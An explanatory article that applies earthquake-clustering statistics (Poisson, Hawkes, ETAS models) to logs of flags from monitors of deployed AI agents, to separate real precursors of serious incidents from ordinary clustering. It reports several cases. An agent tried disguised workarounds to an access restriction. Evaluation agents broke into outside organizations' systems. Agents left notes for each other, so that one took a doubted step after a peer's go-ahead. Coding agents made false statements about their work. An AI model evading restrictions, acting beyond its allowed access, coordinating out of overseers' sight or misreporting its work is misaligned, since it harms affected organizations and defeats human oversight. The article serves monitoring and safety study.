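# Telling precursors of AI incidents from the ordinary clustering of anomalies

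## What do monitors of deployed AI flag, and why do the flags come in clusters?

Companies that let AI agents carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision increasingly use automated monitors to read what the agents do. The monitor, often a language model itself, compares the agent's actions in a session with what the user asked for and what the rules allow, then passes suspicious cases to staff, who can fix the small problems. Staff may also hope that small problems will help them anticipate large ones, as a small earthquake sometimes comes before a big one. Seismologists have worked on this question for decades. Their main difficulty is that earthquakes cluster whether or not a large one is coming, and anomalies in logs of AI behavior also cluster without a larger incident to explain them.

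OpenAI released unusually detailed figures on such a monitor in March 2026. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), the company had run it for five months over tens of millions of trajectories from the coding agents its own staff use. A trajectory is the full record of one session, including the model's written reasoning and tool use. The monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, and assigns a category and a severity level. About 1,000 conversations drew a moderate-severity alert, many of them from employees deliberately provoking the agents as a test. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI keeps for rare cases such as coherent scheming, where a model consistently pursues hidden aims.

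"Tens of millions" is imprecise, but if it means twenty million sessions, the moderate alerts come to one session in 20,000, and fewer without the deliberate tests. The absence of top-level alerts is harder to interpret because OpenAI acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure the monitor's false-negative rate, the share of bad cases it misses, on open-ended real traffic. The monitor did flag every interaction that employees had reported independently, but employees tend to report what is easy to notice. Less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from custom or local setups, also ran outside the monitor's coverage, which could still mean up to 20,000 of the twenty million sessions.

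### Flags, near misses and target incidents

A *flag* is one record in which a monitor marks a model's behavior as anomalous. In one example that Tarre recounted, an agent met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction, some of them disguised. It then switched to an approach that respected the restriction, and no harm resulted.

Safety researchers would call some flagged events near misses. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) distinguish events from hazards, which are conditions of a system that could lead to trouble. They divide events into harm events, which cause harm, and *near misses*, which could have caused harm but did not, and they call both kinds "incidents". Forecasting needs a narrower term. A *target incident* is the serious event to be forecast, with its type, severity and time window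 fixed in advance. Otherwise, almost any later trouble can pass for the predicted incident.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for defining a target incident. The definition specifies who or what is at risk, what creates the opportunity for harm, which countable event counts as the harm, and over what period. For example, a company that tests hacking skills might count how many evaluation runs that are supposed to have no internet access break into an outside organization's systems each month.

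The same authors define *exposure* as the opportunity for harm to occur. For AI agents, it is the amount of model activity in which an anomaly or incident could have happened. The unit matters because a session of a few seconds and a session of 34 hours each count as one session, though the agent has far more chances to go wrong in the longer one. The *base rate* is the long-run frequency of target incidents per unit of exposure or time.

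The base rate of rare events is very uncertain, even with a lot of data. Suppose OpenAI's five months covered twenty million sessions and the monitor would have caught every case of the worst kind. Finding zero cases in $n$ independent sessions is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about $3/n$, which here is one in 6.7 million sessions. If the monitor catches only one in ten such cases, the bound rises tenfold, to about one in 670,000. Sessions that share a model and instructions are not independent, so both bounds are somewhat optimistic.

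A *precursor* is a signal seen before a target incident that raises its probability above what ordinary clustering already implies. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on June 27, 2026, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in an evaluation, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. About two weeks later, agents from OpenAI's evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. To treat the alert on June 27 as the warning it resembles in hindsight, the staff would have needed to know how often alerts of that kind arrive, how often they arrive together, and how often anything serious follows. They would have needed those rates to judge whether a burst of flags changes the probability of a serious event, and by how much.

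### Where bursts come from

Some bursts of alerts can occur by chance. A thousand alerts over five months average just under seven a day. If they arrived independently at a constant rate, about six of the 150 days would still bring twelve or more, and anyone watching the log would probably notice those days.

For larger bursts it helps to split the count into its parts. The expected number of records in a period is

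$$N = E \cdot a \cdot d$$

where $E$ is exposure, $a$ is the number of anomalies per unit of exposure, and $d$ is the share of anomalies that end up on record. A jump in any of the three raises $N$, and only a jump in $a$ means that the models are behaving worse.

A shared fault is probably the most common reason for a jump in $a$. Sessions that look separate often run on the same model, with the same instructions, in copies of the same environment, so one defect appears in many of them at once. A shared fault partly explains the access-denied case. OpenAI traced that case to the wording of the developer prompt, the standing instructions that the agent receives before a user's request, and rewrote the prompt. Similar cases became less frequent but did not stop.

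A new model version can also cause a burst of flags overnight, because every session that moves to it takes on its tendencies on the same day. After four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic built simulated tasks that recreated parts of them. In one of these tasks, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the later Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A company that swapped one of these models for another could see its flag rate more than double, or fall by half, with no change in what its users were doing. Such a burst deserves attention because the defect behind the mild flags may also make a target incident more likely, though the number of flags does not measure how much more likely.

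Rising use raises the counts by increasing $E$. If staff run twice as many sessions and each session is as risky as before, the log collects flags twice as fast. The expected number of target incidents per week also doubles, so a growing company has reason to worry about rising counts even when it has no reason to think that something new has gone wrong.

A few unusual users or tasks can also account for most of a log's entries. In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs for cases in which Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have had no connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which the model then broke into a real organization's systems. Four of the six were attempts at a single exercise, in which the fictional target company happened to share its name with a real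 website. Anthropic counted those four as one incident, and so reported three in total. A count of runs would have shown a cluster of four, all resulting from one badly chosen name. In a log of everyday use, one employee's script that sends an agent the same strange request hundreds of times could have a similar effect. Such bursts reveal little beyond the task or user that produced them.

Duplicate records inflate the count without any extra events. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization that keeps a public monitor of AI incidents from news reports, has two records dated August 6, 2026 that appear to describe the same event, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* and *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing*. One mentions modifications to another company's systems, while the other reports no damage, so a program that compared only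 the wording could easily keep both. Counting news reports instead of incidents inflates the total much more. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on volunteers' submissions, held about 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents in October 2025, an average of more than four per incident.

Changes in $d$ can also produce clusters. When a company installs a more sensitive detector, or runs an existing one over old records, flags appear in bulk regardless of what the models are doing at the time. In an extreme case, Anthropic widened its follow-up search to roughly 481 million transcripts, and an initial filter for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them. Claude then reviewed those 9.2 million and found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. On a chart of flags by scan date, the 9.2 million would far outnumber everything before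 them. A detector can also make a period look quieter than it was by missing relevant records. Anthropic's first scan had missed a whole set of transcripts with internet access, including those of an incident in January.

Which incidents enter public records depends partly on the press. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about such cases, noted that Google had known since July about three intrusions by its Gemini model and disclosed them only when *The Wall Street Journal* contacted it. One reported case sends journalists looking for others and gives companies a reason to disclose incidents they might otherwise have kept private.

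Finally, one event can cause another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the clearest example so far. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a place to leave notes for one another. The first note dates from May 12, when an agent asked others for a missing file. Later agents read earlier notes and changed their plans because of them. One agent had stopped, doubting that its next step was allowed, but took the step after another agent posted a go-ahead. It might not have done so without that message. Such events trigger others as an earthquake triggers aftershocks, and this is the only cause on this list by which the events in a burst can produce more events.

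### Why dates alone cannot separate a shared cause from triggering

Suppose a company has only the dates of its flags. It has removed duplicates, the detector has not changed, and use is steady. If six flags arrive on Monday, when one would be normal, two quite different systems could have produced them.

In the first system, flags never affect one another. In most weeks, the system averages one flag a day. In one week out of ten, a fault in the test environment raises the average to five a day for the whole week. Six flags on a Monday are about 286 times as likely in a faulty week as in a normal one (the ratio is $5^6 e^{-4}$). The odds of a faulty week were one to nine before Monday and are now about 32 to one, a probability of 97%. The forecast for Tuesday is therefore $0.97 \times 5 + 0.03 \times 1$, or about 4.9 flags.

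The second system has no faults. One flag a day arises on its own, and each flag triggers 0.65 more the next day, on average. After six flags on Monday, the forecast for Tuesday is also $1 + 6 \times 0.65 = 4.9$.

So in both systems a burst on Monday makes a busy Tuesday much more likely. In the first system, no flag causes another; Monday's flags are evidence of a fault that also produces Tuesday's. A longer record would help somewhat in telling the systems apart, because the expected count stays near five throughout the faulty week but falls to 4.2 on Wednesday and 3.7 on Thursday in the triggering system. But daily counts this small vary by two or more from chance alone, and a fault that engineers repair in stages would produce the same gradual decline. A run of closely spaced flags therefore doesn't prove that misbehavior is spreading from one agent to the next, since a fault like the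 one in the first system could also produce it.

Telling the two systems apart requires information other than dates. One kind is a record of contact, such as a transcript in which one agent reads another's message and then acts on it. OpenAI had such a record. The other kind comes from intervening. Repairing the fault ends the burst in the first system, while cutting the agents off from one another ends it in the second.

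Real cases can combine spread between agents with shared causes. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service that carried its agents' messages, which wiped the messages as a side effect. By July 8, agents stuck on very hard tasks had found another way to leave notes, and others had joined in. Messages explain how the behavior spread among agents, but not why it restarted after the earlier messages were wiped. The restart more likely happened because the agents ran on the same model and had tasks that the model could not solve.

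The distinction also matters for forecasting a target incident. If a hidden condition causes the flags, they help predict the target incident only to the extent that the condition also makes that incident more likely. If events trigger one another, any event could lead to a worse one, and stopping a mild event may prevent a serious one.

### The disclosures of summer 2026

Several of these mechanisms were at work together in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. In direct response, Anthropic began searching its evaluation records on July 23, identified three incidents by the next day, and published them on July 30. The UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing on August 4, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and Meta's case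 was in the news by August 6. Incidents from four organizations thus became public in just over two weeks, and more followed in September.

| Event | When it happened | When it became public | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | September | Anthropic was assembling transcripts for an outside review |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | from April | July 30 | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure |
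| Google's three intrusions | May | September | A newspaper asked |
| OpenAI agents' attack on RubyGems, a software library | May | September | Outside authors published a report |
| OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face | July | July 16 and 21 | Hugging Face and then OpenAI disclosed it |

The events in the table span more than six months, but the disclosures span only about two. Anthropic's incident came first, in January, half a year before the OpenAI intrusion. Because OpenAI's disclosure came first, the incidents can seem to have spread from OpenAI to Anthropic, Meta and Google, when the disclosure actually prompted a search. The delays also vary widely. Google's case happened in May, and the company learned of it only at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). The public heard in September.

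Some of the clustering was real rather than an effect of reporting, and most of it had a shared cause. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in test environments from an outside partner, Irregular, where a misconfiguration had left internet access open. Irregular was also Meta's testing partner, and The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes a spokesperson calling Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue". Moon's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (2026) attributes Google's case to a misconfiguration by a testing partner too. These incidents clustered because the test environments had similar misconfigurations, not because the models influenced one another. Two other cases don't fit this pattern. The British institute had given the model internet access on purpose, and OpenAI's agents got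 around controls that were in place.

The estimated rate of such incidents depends heavily on the choice of exposure, so someone could choose a rate to alarm or reassure readers. In Anthropic's data, three incidents in 141,006 runs is one in 47,000, while four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million. The two rates differ by a factor of about 2,500. The runs were cyber evaluations in which Claude could have reached the internet, which is close to the definition of exposure, although the first scan left some of those out. The transcripts include many from other kinds of work, where such incidents had little or no chance of occurring.

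The count also depends on who searches for incidents, a bias the table does not show. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions. If Anthropic had not looked, those events would not be in any record. A company that did not search its own transcripts adds nothing to the count, regardless of how its models behaved.

### What public incident databases measure

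Most of what outsiders know about how often AI incidents happen comes from the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, both of which draw heavily on news reports. The same three factors apply to these sources as to a company's log, except that press coverage and editorial effort take the place of the detector.

The best-known jump in these data follows the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026), a text analysis of 3,494 records from the OECD's monitor, counted 1,288 incidents in the 107 months before the release and 2,206 in the 23 months after it. The monthly rate rose eightfold, from 12.0 to 95.9, although the paper reports a 4.6-fold rise, which does not match its own rates. The vocabulary of the records also shifted, from facial recognition and autonomous vehicles toward chatbots, hallucination and jailbreaks.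 Millions of people had begun to use a new kind of product, and journalists had begun to write about it. If use had quadrupled and the share of incidents that reached the news had doubled, the count would have risen eightfold with no change in harm per use. The monthly totals neither confirm this explanation nor rule it out. Mengesha and colleagues point out that news sources also skew the mix of incidents toward sudden, dramatic events reported in English and away from slow, diffuse harms.

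Editors can also create clusters through the way they search for incidents. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes how the AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026. Reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led Atherton, who edits the roundups, to look closely at the local press and then work backward in time. This search produced twelve consecutive entries, numbers 1513 to 1524, all from Kosovo, for events that date from August 2025 to May 2026. Other entries among the 148 go back as far as 2020. Someone who downloaded the entries and sorted them by number could not tell that the Kosovo run came from this search. Atherton warns readers not to take such concentrations as a measure of how often harm occurred.

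Autonomous vehicles allow a direct check of how much signal is left after these effects, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those mandatory reports with the vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.123), and shifting one series by up to six months in either direction did not produce a significant match.

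They then applied one set of rules to both series to sort each month into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, expresses the excess over chance as a share of the largest excess possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} = 0.062$$

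A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

The paper counts 85 months, although the dates it gives span only 74. In 46 of the 85, the database had no vehicle incidents, while the mandatory reports had at least one collision every month, so the two could not have agreed in more than half of the months compared. In the other 39 months they agreed about a third of the time, which is better than the fifth or so expected by chance, but still poor. Most of the disagreement comes from the months when the database had no incidents, and no statistical correction can supply the missing data.

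Even good exposure data may not settle whether the incident rate is changing. Over the months with mileage data, the number of vehicle incidents in the database stayed flat while the number per million miles drifted down. Abraham and colleagues take this to mean that growth in driving, not worsening safety, explains the counts. But the downward drift is not statistically significant ($p = 0.274$), so the data are also consistent with a constant rate per mile.

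Corrections can also change the date of a burst. The same group found that raw counts of deepfake incidents surged in 2023, but after they adjusted for media attention and the availability of the tools, the break came in March 2022. They measured availability by the number of GitHub stars for eight software projects, so the earlier date is only as reliable as that proxy. Reporting delays also vary. The mean was 170 days for the vehicle incidents, while the median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. Two kinds of incident that rose in the same week could therefore appear in a database months apart.

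A company that monitors its own agents can collect better data than any of these databases offers. It can count its sessions, it knows when it changed the detector, and it can record when each event happened separately from when somebody found it. It can then correct for rising use and changes in detection before it looks at the pattern of dates. It still has to use a statistical model to account for the remaining clustering, which comes from shared faults and from events that trigger others.

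## How can ordinary clustering be modeled?

A *clustering baseline* is a statistical model of how flags bunch together when no special warning is present. It uses the log so far to calculate the expected number of flags over the next hour or week. The standard baseline for earthquakes is ETAS, the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, in which every event can trigger others. ETAS is easiest to understand as a series of corrections to a much simpler model, in which flags arrive independently at a constant rate.

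### A constant rate, and how bursts break it

Statisticians call the simple model a *Poisson process*. If flags arrive at rate $\lambda$, the chance of exactly $k$ flags in a period of length $T$ is

$$P(N = k) = \frac{(\lambda T)^k e^{-\lambda T}}{k!}$$

The process is memoryless, so twenty flags this morning don't change the forecast for this afternoon. The variance of the counts also equals their mean, so a log that averages 100 flags a week should have a standard deviation of 10.

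Real alert logs can be far more variable than a Poisson process. Gurjar and Camp (2026), in *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series*, studied 251 million alerts from a large American university's intrusion detection system, which is software that watches network traffic for attacks. Alerts in the "critical" class averaged 5.64 a minute. A Poisson process with that mean has a standard deviation of 2.4, and the chance of more than 25 alerts in any given minute is below one in a billion. The actual standard deviation was 14.3, and the busiest minute had 1,225 alerts.

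Some of the excess variation in such a log arises simply because traffic is heavier at some hours than at others. For a log of AI flags, a model can account for this by setting the rate to the product of the three factors introduced earlier, $\lambda(t) = E(t) \cdot a \cdot d$, where exposure $E$ changes from hour to hour. The model is still a Poisson process, because the rate depends on how much people use the agents and not on earlier flags. This correction is easy to make and should come first. If the counts are still too variable, the rate probably has to depend on earlier flags.

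### Letting flags trigger flags

The statistician Alan Hawkes proposed a rate of this kind in 1971, and Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, review the family of models that grew out of it. In a *Hawkes process*, every past flag adds something to the current rate, and the addition fades with time:

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} \eta \, g(t - t_i)$$

Here $\mu$ is the background rate of flags that arise on their own, and the $t_i$ are the times of earlier flags. The function $g$, which integrates to one, describes how the effect of a flag is spread over the time after it. The *branching ratio* $\eta$ is the average number of flags that one flag directly triggers.

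The same process can be pictured as a set of family trees. Background flags arrive at a constant rate, each has $\eta$ children on average, each child has $\eta$ children of its own, and so on. One flag therefore has, on average,

$$\eta + \eta^2 + \eta^3 + \dots = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

descendants, as long as $\eta$ is below 1. At 1 or above, each flag at least replaces itself and the expected number of descendants is infinite. Below 1, the log settles to a long-run average rate of $\mu/(1-\eta)$.

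Suppose a log follows a Hawkes process with 2 background flags a day and a branching ratio of 0.6. The long-run average is $2/0.4 = 5$ flags a day, or 35 a week, of which 14 are background and 21 triggered. Suppose also that the effect of a flag decays exponentially and that a triggered flag follows its parent by a day on average. The standard deviation of the weekly count is then about 12.5, by the variance formula that Laub and colleagues give, compared with 5.9 for a Poisson process with the same mean. A week with 55 or more flags would occur about once in 900 weeks under the Poisson model, so anyone using that model would look for a cause. Under the Hawkes model, 55 is only 1.6 standard deviations above the mean.

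### What ETAS adds

A basic Hawkes process treats all events alike, but a magnitude 7 earthquake has far more aftershocks than a magnitude 4. ETAS, which the statistician Yosihiko Ogata published in 1988, gives each event a size. It builds in three regularities that seismologists had found in earthquake records.

*Omori's law*, from 1894, describes how aftershocks die away. Their rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the main earthquake, so the tenth day brings about a tenth as many as the first. The modern version, the Omori–Utsu law, is

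$$\text{rate} \propto \frac{1}{(t+c)^p}$$

where $c$ is a short delay and $p$ is slightly above 1. The decline is very slow in the long run. By day 100 the rate is still about a hundredth of its value on day 1. An exponential curve that also fell to a tenth between day 1 and day 10 would by then have fallen by a factor of a hundred billion.

Under the *Utsu productivity law*, an earthquake of magnitude $m$ directly triggers $\eta(m) = A e^{\alpha (m - m_0)}$ aftershocks on average, where $m_0$ is the smallest magnitude in the catalog. Helmstetter and Sornette's *Foreshocks and Earthquake Predictability* estimates that in Southern California this number grows by a factor of $10^{0.8}$, or about 6.3, for each additional unit of magnitude.

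The *Gutenberg–Richter law* describes how common earthquakes of each size are. In most catalogs, they become about ten times rarer with each unit increase in magnitude. As a probability density, this is $f(m) = \beta e^{-\beta(m - m_0)}$.

ETAS multiplies and adds these parts. The rate of earthquakes of magnitude $m$ at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t, m) = f(m) \left[ \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} \eta(m_i) \, g(t - t_i) \right]$$

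where $g$ now has the Omori–Utsu shape. The branching ratio is the average of $\eta(m)$ over all magnitudes, which works out to $A\beta/(\beta - \alpha)$ if $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$. Small earthquakes account for much of it. With the Californian figures, each step up in magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer but only 6.3 times as productive, so the larger class as a whole triggers about a third fewer aftershocks than the one below it. A catalog that leaves out the small events therefore leaves out a good deal of the triggering.

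ETAS has no separate category for foreshocks. Any earthquake can trigger a larger one, and if it does, seismologists call it a foreshock afterwards.

### From earthquakes to a log of flags

Each part of the model has a plausible counterpart in a log of AI behavior, but nobody has established laws for flags like the three laws for earthquakes.

| Part of the model | Earthquakes | Flags |
|---|---|---|
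| Background rate | Slow movement of tectonic plates | Exposure, times the rate of independent anomalies, times the share that the monitor records |
| Decay | Omori–Utsu law | Minutes within a session, perhaps weeks where agents leave notes for one another |
| Productivity | Grows with magnitude | May grow with severity |
| Size distribution | Gutenberg–Richter law | Share of flags at each severity level |
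| Location | Epicenter | Model, test environment, team or user |

The background needs the most work. Several model versions usually run at once, and each has its own tendency to misbehave, so a sensible form is

$$\mu(t) = d(t) \sum_v E_v(t) \, a_v$$

where $E_v$ is the exposure of version $v$, $a_v$ its rate of background anomalies per unit of exposure, and $d$ the share of anomalies that the detector records. When staff move from one version to another, the background changes on that day by a known amount of exposure and a rate that the fit can estimate. A detector upgrade enters as a jump in $d$ on the date of the upgrade. Only relative changes in $d$ can be estimated from the log itself, since a lax detector on a badly behaved model produces the same counts as a strict detector on a better one.

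The dates of these changes should come from the company's deployment records, not from the flags, because an analyst who assumes a "detector change" wherever the counts jump will explain away every burst.

The decay time also differs widely between systems. A coding agent that misreads a file may make a second mistake two minutes later because the misreading is still in its working context. A note that one agent leaves for others can take effect whenever the next agent opens it. A single exponential curve fits the coding case reasonably well, but a log with both kinds of triggering would need at least two curves, or one that decays slowly, like Omori's.

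The simplest way to model severity is to estimate a separate productivity for each level. Suppose 90% of flags are mild and trigger 0.5 others on average, while the other 10% are serious and trigger 1.5. The overall branching ratio is again $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1.5 = 0.6$. There is some reason to expect this pattern in computer systems. *Cardinality-Regularized Hawkes-Granger Model* (2022), which deals with warning logs from data centers, observes that a more critical original error tends to trigger more related events.

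### Fitting the model and checking it

The usual way to estimate the parameters is *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the values under which the observed log would have been most probable. For any model with a rate $\lambda(t)$ and flags at times $t_1, \dots, t_n$ over a period $T$, the logarithm of that probability is

$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \lambda(t_i) - \int_0^T \lambda(t) \, dt$$

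A high rate at the moments when flags arrived raises the sum, and a high rate at any time raises the integral, which is subtracted. With a constant rate, 500 flags in 100 days give $500 \log \lambda - 100\lambda$, which is largest at 5 flags a day, the observed average. A Hawkes model has no such simple solution, so a computer has to search for the maximum.

Laub and colleagues relay a warning that the likelihood can be very flat near its maximum, so that quite different combinations of background and triggering fit almost equally well and the answer depends on where the search for the best fit started. Computing time is less of a concern for most logs. With an exponential decay, it grows in proportion to the number of flags, while other shapes require comparing every pair. If a company has kept only daily or hourly counts, it can use discrete-time versions of the model, and *Estimation of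 Multivariate Discrete Hawkes Processes* (2023) provides fast methods for fitting them to records of incidents.

A fitted model also gives the probability that each flag was a background flag, which is the background rate at that moment divided by the total rate. In the example with 2 background flags a day, a flag that arrives when the total rate is 17 a day has a 2 in 17 chance, or 12%, of having arisen on its own. Seismologists use such probabilities to separate background earthquakes from triggered ones, a procedure they call stochastic declustering. The probabilities could help staff decide which flags to investigate as possible new faults, but they are only as reliable as the model.

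Analysts can check the fit by rescaling time. Let $\Lambda(t)$ be the number of flags the model predicts from the start of the log up to time $t$. They replace each flag's clock time $t_i$ with $\Lambda(t_i)$, which stretches busy periods and shrinks quiet ones. If the model is right, the rescaled times form a Poisson process with rate 1, so the gaps between them follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. A gap of 6, for example, is a period in which the model predicted six flags and none came. A gap at least that long has probability $e^{-6}$, about 0.25%, so a log with a thousand gaps should contain two or three. Twenty would mean that the model's rate stays too high for too long after bursts, or that the monitor was down.

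*Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (Bray and Schoenberg, 2013) describes this check and a related one called thinning. The analyst keeps each event with a probability inversely proportional to the model's rate at that moment, which removes most events from the busy periods, and then looks for leftover clusters. In the example log, where the rate never drops below 2 a day and averages 5, thinning would keep about 40% of the flags. Bray and Schoenberg prefer such methods to single-number tests because these methods can show where a model fails.

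Either check should use data from after the fitting period. A model that passes describes the timing of the flags well, but it can still be wrong about why they cluster.

### Each severity is a fresh draw

The factor $f(m)$ in the ETAS formula stands outside the brackets and does not depend on time or on the history of the catalog. As Helmstetter and Sornette explain, this means the magnitude of each triggered earthquake is drawn independently of the magnitudes of its parent and all other earthquakes. A small tremor in the middle of a swarm has the same chance of triggering a magnitude 7 earthquake as an equally small tremor on a quiet day.

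Applied to flags, the assumption is that past flags affect how many more will come but not how severe each one will be. If one flag in 10,000 is severe, the expected number of severe flags in any period is the expected number of flags divided by 10,000. A burst raises the risk of a severe flag only because it brings more flags, each with the same small chance of being severe. A serious flag raises that risk more than a mild one only if it triggers more flags.

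If this assumption holds, the clustering baseline already contains all the information in the log about the next severe event. If severity instead tends to rise during certain bursts or after certain kinds of flag, those bursts or flags carry information that the baseline lacks, so they could serve as warnings.

The assumption that event sizes are independent may not hold for AI agents. An agent that has found a way around one restriction may use the same trick on a more important one, and agents that share notes can pass on a method as well as a goal. *Functional limiting behaviour of non-stationary marked Hawkes processes under multi-scaling high-intensity regime* (2026) derives results for event sizes that are not independent and identically distributed, but it is theoretical and does not show how sizes behave in any real log. Independence is still the better starting point for a baseline,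 because any departure from it then shows up as an error in the forecast.

Looking only at the flags before past incidents can make the assumption that severities are independent seem false when it is true. In the log where 10% of flags are serious and trigger 1.5 others each, while mild flags trigger 0.5, the average flag triggers 0.6 others. Serious flags contribute 0.15 of that, or a quarter. Tracing triggered incidents back to their direct triggers will therefore lead to a serious flag 25% of the time, two and a half times the share of serious flags in the log, even though every severity is drawn independently. Serious flags are overrepresented before *any* triggered flag, including the mild ones, because they trigger more flags of every severity. Helmstetter and Sornette derive the same effect for earthquakes.

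### A burst of twenty flags

If the log with 2 background flags a day and a branching ratio of 0.6 receives a burst of 20 non-severe flags on top of its usual activity, how likely is a severe event in the following week?

Without the burst, the log would average 35 flags a week. Each of the 20 extra flags has $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ descendants on average, so the burst leads to an expected 30 more. If all 30 arrive within the week, the expected total is 65. At one severe event per 10,000 flags, the expected number of severe events rises from 0.0035 to 0.0065. For numbers this small, the expected number is nearly equal to the probability of at least one severe event.

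After the burst, the probability of a severe event is $0.0065/0.0035 = 1.86$ times what it would be at a constant rate of 5 flags a day. The ratio to the clustering baseline is exactly 1, because that baseline also forecasts 0.0065 after seeing the burst. A team that reported the 1.86 as evidence of a precursor would only be reporting the clustering it already knew about.

The burst would be a warning in the stronger sense if the flags that followed it were more likely to be severe as well as more numerous. If one flag in 5,000 were severe after bursts of this kind, the expected number of severe events would be 0.013, twice the baseline's forecast. Detecting that difference would require a log with a great many such bursts, because a severe event would still follow only about one in 77.

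The figure of 1.86 also depends on how quickly triggered flags arrive. If the delay between a flag and those it directly triggers is exponentially distributed with an average of one day, about 28 of the 30 extra flags arrive within the week and the ratio is 1.81. If the average is five days, only about 13 do, and the ratio drops to 1.37. The rest arrive later, when few people will connect them with the burst.

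The baseline can also lower a forecast. After a long quiet spell, the rate in this log falls to its background level of 2 a day. With a one-day delay, the model then predicts 28 flags over the following week, a fifth fewer than average, and the probability of a severe event is also a fifth lower. Using the long-run average as the reference would therefore understate the risk after bursts and overstate it after quiet weeks.

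### Models of IT and AI logs

The closest established use of these models is in monitoring ordinary computer systems. *Hawkes Processes in Large-Scale Service Systems* (Göbbels, 2023), a master's thesis at TU Delft, modeled the monitoring records of the Dutch bank ING. The records contain automatic warnings and unplanned outages, a division much like the one between flags and target incidents. Göbbels grouped the messages by meaning, then defined event types by combining each group with the system component and application the messages came from. This produced many event types, and the model estimated how much an event of each type raises the rate of every other type.

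The work ran into practical problems that would also arise with a log of AI flags. Göbbels had to fix the decay time beforehand because estimating it together with the strength of triggering was too unstable. ING's engineers had assumed that one event could set off others for up to four hours, but Göbbels chose an exponential curve that falls to 1% of its initial height after 24 hours. One of the fitting methods never converged, even with half as many event types. In a simulation with only six event types and known true values, the estimated triggering strengths were off by 36% on average across the whole set.

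A warning raised the rate of outages about as much as it raised the rate of other warnings, with a difference of 0.6 standard errors. But an outage raised the rate of warnings clearly more than a warning did, with a difference of 5.4 standard errors. In a log like this, many of the warnings near an outage are consequences of it, and an analyst who ignores the order of events could mistake them for precursors.

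Hawkes models do not suit every alert log. Gurjar and Camp tried them on the university's intrusion alerts and found self-excitation only in limited subsets of the data, and the fits did not carry over between severity classes or time scales. They switched to a machine-learning model that used the recent level, variability and trend of the counts. It predicted surges, defined as periods in the top 5% of alert volume, with 98% precision and 89% recall. Clustering alone makes high alert volume much easier to predict, and predicting it is a different task from predicting a serious intrusion.

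*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, November 2026) was the first substantial application of Hawkes-type models to AI agents. The team fitted the models to two collections of agent records. The first, AgentLogs, contains sessions in which coding agents worked on software projects. In 163 sessions from five projects, reviewers had identified 50 invalid actions, such as trying to read a file at the wrong path, and 111 false statements about the project. The team fitted the Hawkes model to 85 sessions and tested it on the other 78, which contained 52 errors. They compared it with a Poisson process whose rate could vary with the project, the type of AI model and the time since the session began. The Hawkes model had the same background terms, so any advantage it had must have come from the history of errors.

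The Hawkes model predicted the timing of errors better, by 10.0 units of log-likelihood, with a 90% interval from 3.0 to 17.6. This gain averages to a factor of about 1.2 in likelihood for each of the 52 errors. The evidence is weaker than this interval suggests. Only 23 of the 52 errors came after an earlier error in the same session, and the model's memory of past errors could improve predictions only for those. An earlier split of the same data, with 20 errors in the test set, had given a timing gain of 1.9, with a 95% interval that included zero. The researchers also call the analysis exploratory because they had already examined the data when they chose the final split.

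The second collection, ODCV-Bench, is larger. It has 950 runs by 12 models on tasks with conflicting goals, with 270 failed tool calls or similar faults among 9,017 scored decisions. The records lack timestamps, so the team counted time in decisions. History again improved the predictions, by 4.2 units per 1,000 decisions (90% interval 1.9 to 7.0), over a comparison model that already accounted for the AI model, the task and the wording of the prompt.

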